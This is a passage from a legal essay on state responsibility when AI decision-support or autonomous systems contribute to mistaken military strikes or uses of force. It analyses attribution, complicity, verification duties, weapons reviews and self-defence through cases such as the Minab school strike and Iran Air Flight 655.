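Boutin also requires that the human conduct caused the breach or helped to cause it. Pacholska denies that state responsibility rests on causation, and holds that an act is attributed to the state simply because a legal rule provides for it. Article 4 indeed contains no causal test. But the International Law Commission also wrote that the event must be "sufficiently connected" to conduct attributable to the state. Some such link is hard to do without, because otherwise a state would answer for any harm that happened near one of its soldiers.

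Boutin's next argument, the most contestable, is that there may be no operator conduct to attribute to the state if the operator formally supervises a system but cannot meaningfully influence the outcome. This draws on the view in philosophy of technology that people and machines act so closely together that nobody can cleanly separate what each did. Automation bias makes the problem worse.

For a decision-support system, though, this seems to confuse whether the officer acted with whether the officer could judge well. The strike does not happen until the officer approves it, so the approval is an act and a cause of the strike, however little thought went into it. The officer's inability to judge well matters for whether anyone was careless, but much less for whether the officer acted. The Commission's remark about junior officials who cannot make final decisions supports this distinction,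 because it makes attribution depend on official capacity and not on influence. Boutin's argument is stronger where a system will fire unless somebody objects within a few seconds, because an officer who never had a real chance to object has hardly even omitted anything.

Boutin concludes from these premises that lawyers should look further back, to the people who developed, bought or deployed the system. A machine's actions can always be traced to human choices, and a decision to deploy a system without verifying its reliability can contribute directly to a violation on the battlefield.

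Pacholska argues more directly from the law of war, which places its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack. The commander who authorises the use of a weapon is an organ of the state, so the decision is the state's, whatever tool carries it out. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) take the same position on autonomous cyber weapons in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, arguing that when a military command fields such a system, attribution does not depend on "who or what executed the action". They think that lawyers who rely on Article 8 make their own task harder by importing the effective-control test, which courts developed for actors outside the state.

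### Boutin's four scenarios

Boutin applies the argument to four kinds of system. The simplest is an object-recognition aid used by an operator who can also see the target. The operator's actions contribute directly to the result, and both writers attribute those actions to the state.

The next case is an air-defence system in automatic mode. The operator may be able to abort an engagement but has very little time and a poor understanding of the situation, so Boutin looks to the people who decided to deploy and activate the system and who set the limits within which it could fire. Pacholska looks to the commander who authorised its use. These will often be the same people, and where they are not, they still belong to the same state.

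The third scenario involves a decision-support system. Boutin would attribute the conduct to the state through either the operator's approval or the decision in the chain of command to use the system, depending on how much control the operator really had. Pacholska would always attribute it through the authorisation of the attack. The state is responsible either way, but a tribunal can end up judging different conduct. In the invented warehouse case, a tribunal following Pacholska would examine what the commander did that day to check that the soldiers were still there. One following Boutin might examine a decision made at a meeting two years earlier, when officials accepted the system without testing how it handled old data. If the commander did everything feasible, that earlier decision may be the only conduct that could amount to a breach.

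A claimant can rely on both, and Pacholska's argument doesn't rule this out. Bo and colleagues also look beyond the person who approves the strike. Some of the experts they consulted see fulfilling the duties of the law of war as a group effort across the chain of command, while others insist that one person, such as the commander, must be responsible for the decision. Bo and colleagues argue that, whichever view is right, the state has to organise the chain so that the people in it can do what the law requires.

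The two views could produce different outcomes in a coalition. Suppose an officer of State A approves a strike using a system that State B chose, configured and operates. If the officer approves it without exercising real judgment, Boutin's reasoning shifts the focus towards B's decision-makers, and a claimant against A would have to rely on A's earlier decision to let its forces work with B's system. On Pacholska's reading, A is responsible for the conduct simply because its officer authorised the strike. That seems the better reading of Article 4, and it prevents A from benefiting from having made its officer's role meaningless.

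Boutin's last scenario is a future system so independent that its link to any human conduct is too weak to support attribution. A lawyer might then treat the machine itself as an agent acting under the state's instructions, direction or control, within Article 8. Boutin mentions Article 7 as a possible answer for a machine that exceeds its authority, but is uneasy about this whole approach because it implies that a machine can be an agent, and would rather preserve the role of humans. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, however, Article 7 applies only to organs and to the bodies covered by Articles 5 and 6, not to those covered by Article 8. A machine that departed from its instructions, which is the situation people worry about, might therefore fall outside the rules.

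Pacholska tests this scenario with a hypothetical military base, whose defensive weapon identifies armed people within a perimeter. Villagers fleeing an armed group at night approach with machetes they carry for protection, and fail to heed the weapon's warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to confirm the threat and authorises fire when they do. In the other, a fully autonomous weapon, able to change its own rules of operation, fires without human confirmation. Pacholska argues that the first attack breaks no rule if the commander could not feasibly have checked further, and without a breach the state is not responsible. The second attack is a breach, which Pacholska attributes to the state through the commander, whose wrongful conduct was deciding to use such a weapon at all.

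Pacholska also proposes that lawyers in future read Article 4 as covering "organs or agents" and count a fully autonomous weapon as an agent, which would make Article 7 apply as well. In 1949 the International Court of Justice described an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska thinks this description could extend to objects, but the word "person" is surely an obstacle. The proposal would fill a gap, since international law has no general rule that makes states answer for their objects, only special regimes for some of them, such as satellites and other space objects.

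Pacholska wants the law to be fair to commanders and fears that if the state's responsibility depends on a commander's wrongful act, a commander whose properly tested weapon malfunctioned will face military justice. But a state can be responsible even if no one charges the officer, so the present law need not have that effect.

### When one state supplies the data and another strikes

Allies share intelligence and, increasingly, the software that sorts it. Supplying a system or a target list does not make a state responsible for every strike that follows, because each state is responsible for its own conduct. Under Article 6, if State A places an analyst at State B's disposal, and the analyst exercises B's governmental authority under B's exclusive direction, the analyst's conduct is attributed to B alone. In the *Chevreau* case, a British consul in Persia lost some papers while temporarily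 running the French consulate, and the arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible. An analyst who works in B's headquarters but still takes orders from A remains A's organ.

Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit an internationally wrongful act is responsible for its assistance if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be wrongful had the helper committed it. The state that commits the act remains responsible for the act itself. The help need not have been essential, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of the Commission's commentary.

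The knowledge requirement excludes many honest mistakes. If A's system nominates the warehouse and A's officials believe that the soldiers are still inside, A has contributed to the flour merchant's death without knowing the facts that would make the attack unlawful. But a state can learn of problems over time. Boutin gives the example of a state whose targeting support leads to recurrent mistakes because its partner approves the suggestions without adequate checks. If the supplier learns of this and continues its support, it risks responsibility. It is less clear whether knowing about a pattern counts as knowing the circumstances of the next strike.

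Lawyers also dispute whether a state that helps another must intend the wrongful act. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the commentary adds that the state must give its aid with a view to facilitating the act. Bo and colleagues report that some writers read this as requiring intent, while on another view it is enough that the supplied weapons contributed materially to the wrongful act. The choice between these views decides most realistic cases, because hardly any government supplies targeting software intending its ally to hit a school.

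Zigane argues that American aid to Israel during the war in Gaza satisfies Article 16, because American officials knew from UN reports of Israeli violations, including some involving AI, and the aid was part of a policy of facilitating Israel's military operations. This argument is serious if knowledge and a significant contribution are enough. If Article 16 requires intent, the argument is incomplete, because a government may want to support an ally's operations without wanting the violations committed in them.

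A supplier state may also breach its own obligations. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires states to "ensure respect" for the law of war. On a broad reading, which some dispute, this includes making reasonable efforts to prevent violations by others. Boutin notes that for this duty it can be enough that the state should have known of the violation. How much a state must do depends on the gravity of the breach, the means reasonably available to it and its influence over those responsible. A state that runs the software its ally depends on has a good deal of influence, because it can correct an entry, restrict a function or switch off access. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids its parties to transfer weapons and components that they know will be used for war crimes. Boutin thinks this ban arguably covers AI made for weapons systems.

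Two states may also be responsible for the same act. If officers in a combined headquarters act on the joint instructions of two governments, or if the headquarters is a joint organ of both, the International Law Commission attributes their conduct to both states. Article 47 then allows the injured state to invoke the responsibility of each for the whole act, so a state whose civilians died in a joint strike would not have to prove which ally's analyst misread an image. The injured state cannot recover more than its total loss, and the two responsible states may settle between themselves how much each bears.

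Article 47 does not apply merely because two states contributed to the same harm. If A carelessly sends old data and B carelessly fails to check it, a tribunal would judge each state's conduct against that state's own obligations. Shared software can make their conduct harder to separate. Suppose a system merges both allies' sensor data, ranks targets by jointly agreed criteria, and assigns each target to whichever ally has an aircraft nearby. It may be impossible to attribute a recommendation to one ally, and the more of the process the allies designed and ran together, the stronger the case for treating the strike as a joint act. If an international organisation such as NATO runs the system, the Articles do not settle whether the organisation or its members are responsible for its conduct.

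## When a mistaken attack in war breaks the law

An analyst's wrong label and a general's approval are both conduct of the state, but the state is responsible for them only if they also breach one of its obligations. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, point out that international law has no separate law of mistakes, and that governments tend to use the word "mistake" to play down failures. After American aircraft struck the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, Pentagon investigators attributed the strike to human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures. *Targeting, the Law of War, and the UCMJ* objects that the investigators cited no authority for treating human error as distinct from a violation of the law of war.

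The Articles on State Responsibility contain a short list of general defences, such as *force majeure* and necessity. None depends on fault or error, according to *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, an entry in a legal reference work by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. A state that pleads mistake must therefore show that the obligation itself allows for mistakes. A state's breach is still easier to establish than a war crime, because not every violation of the rules of armed conflict is a war crime, as Rona (2026) notes in *The Iranian School Strike*.

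### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in military operations. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, reads this as binding everyone involved in an attack, at every stage. It would cover the analyst who files a satellite picture as well as the officer who approves the strike months later. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. If it becomes clear that they have chosen a civilian target, the attackers must call off the strike or put it on hold. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the Protocol, but the duty to verify binds them as customary law.

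When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Several other states have used similar words. The time available to check a target can range from seconds for a patrol under fire to months for a planner selecting fixed targets for the first day of a war.

Lawyers judge attackers on the information available at the time, but Boothby adds that attackers must obtain as much relevant information as they can beforehand, so a commander gains nothing by not looking for it. Natali Gbele's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) explains that officers who strike from a distance depend on other people's intelligence but must still assess how reliable it is. Gbele cites the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for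 the war crimes tribunal. The committee expected commanders to set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, and to make sure their forces used the technical means they had.

If doubt remains after these checks, the presumption of civilian status applies. States disagree about how much doubt is enough. The United Kingdom declared that the presumption for persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* once said that customary law contained no such presumption, but since 2023 it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. None of these texts gives a percentage. If a system reports 80 per cent confidence that a building is a barracks, that score does not settle whether the presumption applies,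 because the commander must consider all the available information, and a playground in the latest photograph might outweigh the score.

A case from 1998 shows how a tribunal can apply these duties when nobody knows what went wrong. On 5 June, during its war with Ethiopia, Eritrea sent four aircraft one after another towards Mekele airport. Two of them dropped cluster bombs around the Ayder School, about seven kilometres from the airport. Ethiopia said the bombs killed 53 civilians, including 12 schoolchildren. The two countries later went to arbitration, and the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* (2004) rejected the charge that Eritrea had deliberately targeted the neighbourhood. The arbitrators could not tell why the bombs had fallen there. Both aiming computers might have contained the same wrong data, one pilot might have released too early, or the other might have aimed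 at the smoke from the previous attack.

The Claims Commission nevertheless held Eritrea liable for the deaths, injuries and damage. It accepted that Eritrea had to use some inexperienced pilots and ground crew, and that the law does not require precautions that are practically impossible. But two out of three bombing runs had come nowhere near their targets, which indicated "a lack of essential care". Eritrea had then questioned only one of the two pilots and had not inspected either computer. Eritrea held the critical evidence and did not produce it, so the Commission drew inferences against Eritrea.

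Ethiopia proved a breach by clear and convincing evidence without showing whether a computer, a programmer or a pilot had failed. A claimant could use the same reasoning in a case involving an opaque AI system, although one wrong recommendation among hundreds of good ones would be weaker evidence of carelessness than two errors out of three.

### Four standards for judging a mistake

An attacker who does everything feasible to verify a target and still hits civilians has not breached the duty to verify. Lawyers disagree about whether the attack violates distinction, the separate rule against making civilians the object of attack. Pacholska describes two readings. Some scholars say even a blameless mistake violates the rule, because the treaty requires wilfulness for the grave breach of attacking civilians but does not mention it in the basic rule. Others say that "directing" an attack at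 civilians implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake can negate.

Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, examined the standard of honest and reasonable mistake at length in 2020, after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner. The standard requires that the attackers honestly and reasonably believed the target was military. The best argument for it is that soldiers can act only on what they are able to find out, and a rule that careful people cannot avoid breaking gives them no guidance. The main objection is that it leaves the victims to bear the harm done by a state's weapons. It may also test the wrong person's belief. An officer may quite reasonably believe a false file that shows no sign of error, even though another part of the same state produced the falsehood.

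The reasonable-commander standard is based more on conduct than belief. The test is what a competent commander would have done with the time and information available, which suits terms such as "feasible" and "excessive" that no one can apply mechanically. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, fear that AI will lower the standard without anyone deciding to. If very fast approvals become routine, they start to look reasonable. They cite an American ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, which would give a single reviewer 3.6 seconds for each. The danger is real, but courts need not accept a lower standard. They can treat what most armies do as evidence of what is reasonable without letting it define the term, and a state that sets the pace of a planned campaign can't easily argue that its officers had no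 time.

Due diligence shifts the focus to whether the state, as an organisation, made reasonable efforts to prevent the harm, given its means and what it knew. This suits errors that start in a neglected database or a badly run test programme. Hathaway and Khan drew on the American military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and concluded that many errors were predictable results of a system that learned little from earlier ones. Hathaway's proposals for reform, written without Khan, emphasise a state's duty to correct systems that produce repeated mistakes. As the only test, however, due diligence could dilute Article 57, because a government might point to good manuals and training to excuse its officers for not making a check they could easily have made. It works better as an addition to the duty to verify than as a replacement.

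Strict liability would make the state pay without proof of fault. Yaël Ronen, a legal scholar, argued in 2009 that states should compensate civilians for incidental injury even when the attack was lawful. Crootof proposed in 2016 that states be liable for "war torts", serious violations of the law of war caused by autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone was careless. The case for both proposals is strongest where software is opaque, because the family of the dead cannot find out why a model failed. The state chose the model, benefits from it and can spread the cost. A state that expects to pay for every error also has a reason to test more. But a rich state might come to treat the payments as a price for killing civilians, and liability without a finding of fault may carry much less condemnation.

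States broadly accept some form of reasonableness standard. The British definition of "feasible" rests on it, and Just Security reports that the United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful satisfies distinction. Pacholska finds modest support for the same position in case law, including a 2005 award by the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) also concludes that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake excludes state responsibility in the law of war, though it describes practice on mistake of fact in general as inconsistent. States have not accepted strict liability for mistaken attacks. They often pay victims *ex gratia* (without admitting a legal duty), and some scholars infer that states see honest mistakes as lawful. But Pacholska notes that states also pay this way for many obvious violations,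 so the form of payment is little evidence of whether they consider an attack lawful.

### What a reasonable commander should know about the software

Gbele argues that once a decision-support system shapes the choice of targets, the duty to verify extends to the system's reliability. This follows from the older rule about intelligence, which requires a commander to ask whether an informant is trustworthy. The commander needs to know how often the system is wrong, how old its information is, and whether anyone has tested it in similar conditions, but does not need to understand how a neural network works.

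An officer needs to know how many of a system's recommendations are likely to be wrong in a particular place, and a general accuracy figure does not provide that. Suppose that in tests a system correctly flagged 95 per cent of military buildings and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of civilian ones. At those rates, in a district with 40 military buildings and 4,000 civilian ones, it would flag 38 military buildings and 80 civilian ones, so about two out of three flagged buildings would be civilian. An officer who saw only the test results might wrongly conclude that a flagged building was almost certainly military.

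*Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) finds that states neither agree on nor clearly understand how much error to tolerate in autonomous weapons, or how accurate such weapons must be. A system's ability to recognise what it must not attack matters as well as its ability to find targets. Bo also warns against measuring the machine alone, since errors arise from people and software working together. A model with a low error rate may do more damage than a less accurate one if its users stop checking its output.

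A model that scores well in tests can still mislead a commander. It may classify every image correctly, but if the images are ten years old, they may not show what is there now. A model trained on pictures of isolated bases in open country may also perform badly in a town where soldiers and shopkeepers use the same kind of truck, and a commander there could learn very little from test results in open country.

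Most commanders cannot discover these things during an operation. The state's testers and buyers have to find them and show them to the user in a usable form, with the date of the underlying picture beside the recommendation. If they don't, the commander may have acted reasonably on what was on the screen while the state failed in its duty of constant care.

### Old data and the Minab strike

Bo applies this reasoning to Minab in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Military planners can choose which datasets such a platform uses for its recommendations. The platforms can also flag how recent the data is and prompt further checks, such as adding a newer satellite image. Bo argues that if the system received outdated data, the failure to configure it properly and ensure that its data was recent would itself breach the duty to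 take feasible precautions.

On this argument, the breach could lie in a setting that someone chose or neglected before the war, even if the approving officer did nothing wrong on the day. The argument is persuasive where the function already exists and using it takes little effort. Boothby's point about timing also supports it, because the long military build-up gave planners ample time to choose the first day's targets carefully.

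But the argument applies only if Maven processed the entry for the school, and no public evidence shows that it did. If planners took the entry straight from the database, their failure was not checking it, and the software's settings are irrelevant. A recency setting also depends on accurate dates. If a clerk saves a 2013 record again in 2025, the system may treat it as new. Planners also can't exclude everything old, since a bunker built in 1990 is probably still a bunker. A more sensible rule would require a fresh look at any target whose picture is old before anyone approves it.

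The argument that the Minab strike broke the law does not depend on the software's role. Just Security argues that feasible verification requires at least reasonably current data. It finds the strike hard to reconcile with that requirement because the target was fixed and its conversion was visible in unclassified imagery. Lawfare adds that failing to keep lists of protected sites up to date could also violate the law.

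There is also evidence that the state knew its records were unreliable. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a Sky documentary in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said that internal rules required developed targets to be revalidated every three to five years. The analyst said that staff routinely warned their superiors that records had gone years without review, and that the leadership considered this level of maintenance acceptable. If this is true, a wrong entry somewhere on the list was foreseeable, even to people who had never heard of this school.

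Given these facts, the state's responsibility is much the same whichever standard applies. The American belief about the building may have been honest, but it was unreasonable for a state that had those images, those warnings and that much time. Human Rights Watch concluded that the violation could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake". This assessment would change only if the unpublished Pentagon review showed that a serious check had failed for some unforeseeable reason.

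A further breach may have occurred later the same morning. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and those that followed. If the operators had learned that children were inside and could still have stopped the later missiles, they had a duty to cancel or suspend the attack. If those missiles were already in flight and nobody could redirect them, the question would be whether the planners should have allowed time to reassess the target.

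Boothby also thinks that Iran, by locating a school so close to a military compound, appears to have breached its own duty under Article 58 to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations. That would not excuse the United States, because under Article 51 of the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations to civilians, including the duty to take precautions.

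### Current data and an error nobody can explain

Stale data is the easier case because someone could have found the right answer. Suppose instead that the file on the flour merchant's warehouse is accurate and a drone filmed the building an hour ago, but the model classifies men loading sacks as soldiers loading shells. The officer approves a strike, and engineers who later examine the model cannot explain the error.

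If the officer had the video on a second screen and twenty minutes to spare but did not watch it, the state breached the duty to verify. Finding a breach does not require explaining why the model made its mistake, because a feasible check would probably have caught it. The outcome is different if the enemy was firing rockets from the same street, testers had found few false alarms in similar towns, and an analyst who watched the video also thought the men were soldiers. If no further check was feasible in the time available, the state did not breach the duty to verify, and it did not breach distinction under the standard of honest and reasonable mistake. The state would still be responsible under the purely objective reading of distinction, and under Ronen's proposal it would have to pay compensation even though it had done nothing unlawful.

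Gbele asks whether anyone can satisfy the duty to verify while relying on a system that is hard to examine. Opacity alone does not justify a complete ban, since soldiers have long relied on sniffer dogs without knowing exactly what the dog has smelled. They can do so responsibly because handlers test the dogs and someone else checks the find. The less a user can inspect how a system reached its recommendation, the more the user needs good test results and a second source that does not depend on the same model or data. Another program that draws on the same images is not an independent source.

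Errors also alert the state to a problem, even if no engineer can explain them. The first misclassified warehouse might be an accident that no reasonable tester would have foreseen. By the third, the state knows that the model confuses sacks with shells, and constant care requires the state to restrict the function or add a check until someone fixes the problem. At Mekele, the Claims Commission faulted Eritrea for failing to prevent a recurrence as well as for the bad bombing runs.

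### Weapons reviews and the duty to buy carefully

Some precautions are possible only before a system reaches a headquarters. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy instead.

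It is unsettled whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. They are not weapons in the ordinary sense, and a very broad reading of "means of warfare" would require legal review of maps and binoculars. But software that suggests people or buildings to attack influences who dies far more directly than a map does. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar whom Bo cites, has argued for the legal review of AI decision-support systems. One practical reason to review them early, according to Bo, is that a state could later modify some of them to attack without a human decision. If the state had skipped the review because an officer approved every target, it would then be fielding an autonomous weapon that no lawyer had examined.

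The most workable test for whether a system needs a review is its function. A program that ranks targets or estimates civilian harm would need one, but a program that schedules lorry repairs would not. The review would rarely end in a ban, since hardly any decision-support system is unlawful in every use. It would be useful mainly for the conditions reviewers set, such as forbidding use in towns until testers have measured the system's errors there. Reviewers would also have to decide when an update makes the software new again, because retraining can change a model's behaviour while its name and screen stay the same.

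A state that reads Article 36 narrowly still has to comply with Article 57. Gbele notes that the precautions in Article 57 concern the means and methods of a particular attack, so they apply to a targeting decision whether or not the software counts as a means of warfare. But an officer about to order a strike has no time for months of testing. If a ministry buys a system without securing the right to see its test results and data sources, its commanders will predictably lack that information later. Commercial secrecy is a poor excuse, because the ministry could have negotiated different terms.

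Boutin goes further and argues that states must build legal compliance into military AI at the design stage. On this view, the duty to respect and ensure respect for the law of war already applies when a state develops or acquires the technology, so a state could be responsible for carelessly designing or buying a system, as well as for a later strike. Designers of a system like Maven might make the software hold back a target until someone had looked at a recent image, or display contrary evidence as prominently as the recommendation. They could not do the same for the whole law of war, because no treaty defines how much civilian harm is "excessive", and a program that turned that judgement into a number would only hide its designers' choice. A hard block could also stop a lawful strike that soldiers urgently needed for their own defence. The argument is therefore most convincing for simple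 checks, such as the date of an image, which can make a known mistake difficult to repeat without deciding in advance whether an attack is lawful.

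## When a state uses force because of a false warning

A false warning from an AI system could lead a state to use force when it has no right to. For example, the system might report an attack by missiles, aircraft or warships, and the state might strike in self-defence before learning that nobody had attacked. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this requires an actual attack or only good reason to believe that one occurred.

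### Two readings of Article 51

On the strict reading, a state may defend itself only if an attack has actually occurred or, for governments that accept anticipatory self-defence, is imminent. A state that is mistaken about the attack has used unlawful force, however careful it was. The wording of Article 51 favours this view.

Some case law also supports the view that a mistaken belief in an attack does not justify force. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice examined American attacks on Iranian platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States claimed self-defence because a missile had hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* and a mine had damaged the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*. The court held that the United States had to prove an armed attack by Iran and had failed to do so. A state whose only evidence was a false alarm could not meet that burden. However, both ships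 had really been hit, and the dispute was over who did it. That differs from a case in which a careful state detects an attack that never happened.

RMLNLU Law Review relies on an older incident from 1904, when the Russian navy fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission found the firing unjustifiable but did not find the Russian commander negligent, and the law review treats this as a case of absolute liability. The precedent is useful, but it predates the UN Charter by four decades.

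On the other reading, an honest and objectively reasonable belief in an attack is enough. Milanovic raised the problem on the blog EJIL: Talk! in 2020 with two examples: an air-defence officer who mistakes an airliner for a cruise missile, and a government that goes to war because of imperfect intelligence. He tentatively accepted a defence of reasonable mistake, but only for on-the-spot reactions where the need for self-defence seemed "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation", a phrase the American statesman Daniel Webster wrote about the 1837 British raid on the steamer *Caroline*. This defence could cover the officer but hardly the government.

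The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, has no such limit. It requires a state to determine reasonably, "based on the information available at the time", that an attack has occurred or is about to occur. Under that test, a government that used force after deliberating for a week over convincing but false intelligence might have acted lawfully.

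A broad defence of reasonable mistake helps governments that want a pretext, since they can keep the supposed intelligence secret. It also makes the mistaken strike lawful, so the state under attack may have no right to fight back even though it has done nothing wrong. One solution is to treat the mistake as an excuse, so that the strike remains wrongful but the attacker escapes some of the consequences. Vidmar, who applies this distinction between lawful and excused acts to the use of force, notes that international law has no central court with compulsory jurisdiction to consider excuses case by case.

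### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. It is the best-documented modern case of mistaken self-defence, and the ship's computer had provided correct data. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of the American inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, and his superiors' comments.

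The crew had reason to expect trouble. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit another American warship, the *Stark*, and the navy had since told captains they need not wait for someone to shoot at them before firing. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. Intelligence reports warned of an unusual attack around the 4 July weekend. That morning, Iranian gunboats fired on the *Vincennes*'s helicopter, and the cruiser was in a gun battle with them when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late.

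The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, detected the Airbus at 47 nautical miles. Its data were accurate and showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor, with its transponder sending a civilian code. But Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, so the crew had to identify the plane.

The crew misidentified the aircraft almost immediately. An operator picked up a momentary military signal with a code that intelligence officers had linked to Iranian F-14s. The signal may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had set the identification device to interrogate that area, and it tracked a moving aircraft only if someone adjusted it by hand. The operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the operations room questioned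 the identification.

Shortly before the captain decided to fire, a crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the most reasonable explanation was stress and "scenario fulfillment," in which a person convinced of what is happening may reject data that do not fit. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking it against the screen in front of him.

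Captain Will Rogers was busy with the gunboats. He had known about the aircraft for about four minutes and, by Crist's estimate, had less than one minute to make the final decision. American ships had repeatedly warned the aircraft on civilian and military distress frequencies and received no answer. Rogers had planned to engage it at 20 miles but let it come closer. He then fired two missiles, which hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, about eight miles from the ship.

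Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive, given everything else that pointed to an attack. Both supported the decision to fire, and Crowe said Iran bore the main responsibility because it had started the gun battle and let an airliner fly into it. Crist gave the air-threat adviser a letter of censure, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered it withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation.

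According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found that it was flying more slowly, climbing and inside the corridor.

The crew would have done better to trust their screens, so automation bias does not explain this error. The display design did contribute, because the large screens Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time. The newspaper article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

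### Iran's claim and the settlement

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. The American reply of 1991, printed in the Court's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (2000), described shooting down the aircraft as a necessary act of self-defence. According to the reply, the aircraft had left a partly military airfield during a battle, flown straight towards the ship, ignored warnings and come within range to fire the missiles that Iran had used against shipping.

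The United States also suggested that a state might not be responsible if it was mistaken about whether an armed attack was under way. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree in that setting, according to Ashley Deeks, an American law professor who draws on Milanovic's research. This is valuable evidence of what states accept, but it concerns one ship's captain who had a few minutes to act in the middle of a battle, so it gives little support to a government that bombs another country after studying a report.

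The American defence has a weakness even on the more generous reading. Crowe and Crist asked whether Rogers acted reasonably on what his crew told him, and he may well have done. But the crew's conduct was also that of the United States. A glance at a screen would have corrected the report of a descent, and it is hard to call a state's belief reasonable when its own instruments contradicted it.

The International Court of Justice never ruled on any of this. Iran based the court's jurisdiction on three treaties: the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the Montreal Convention on crimes against aircraft and, 14 months into the case, a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States. The American lawyers objected to all three, arguing that the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had not made a decision that Iran could appeal, that the Montreal Convention did not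 cover acts of armed forces, and that the friendship treaty had no connection with the dispute. They also complained that Iran had not tried to negotiate. Iran replied in its written observations that the two governments clearly disagreed about who was responsible.

In August 1994, a month before the hearings on these objections, the two governments told the International Court of Justice that they were negotiating (*Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*). They settled in February 1996, and the court removed the case from its list (International Court of Justice, 1996).

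Under the *Settlement Agreement* published by the International Court of Justice, the United States paid $131.8 million. Of this, $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The two governments noted that the United States had expressed "deep regret" and agreed that the settlement would not be a legal precedent. The text contains no admission that the shooting was unlawful.

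The remaining $70 million had little to do with the airliner. American officials told The Spokesman-Review that it settled Iranian banking claims and would go into accounts used to pay private American claims against Iran, along with Iran's costs at the tribunal that heard those claims. The Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal (1996) recorded that the total included funds from existing accounts, so some of the $70 million was not new money. Iran's state news agency reported that $30 million was compensation for the aircraft, but American officials denied this.

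The United States had offered to compensate families from the start. Iran had refused to let its citizens take the money, but many families from other countries accepted it, while others sued in American courts. The U.S. Department of Justice also advised that the government could use the Judgment Fund, which pays court judgments and settlements against the United States, to settle with other countries whose citizens had died.

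Since 1998, Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention has required states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. But it does not modify the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, as the ICAO Council noted in its 2025 decision on Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which was shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Article 3 *bis* therefore doesn't settle whether a state is responsible if it reasonably mistakes an airliner for an attacker. Russia has appealed against the Council's decision, according to International Law Blog's *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (2026).

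### A flawed defensive system

Deeks tests the law on three invented cases. In each, State A has armed underwater vehicles that stay at sea indefinitely and fire by themselves when they detect an attack. In the simplest case, two warships of State B pass innocently through A's territorial sea. The software malfunctions and classifies the ships as an imminent threat, and the vehicles sink both.

On the strict reading of Article 51, A is responsible. If reasonable belief is enough, a tribunal would have to examine what the people who built, tested and deployed the software had good reason to expect, because software itself has no beliefs. Deeks tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way, much as in wartime targeting. To meet that standard, A would need enough good training data, tests under realistic conditions, a proper legal review, and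 limits that keep any force necessary and proportionate.

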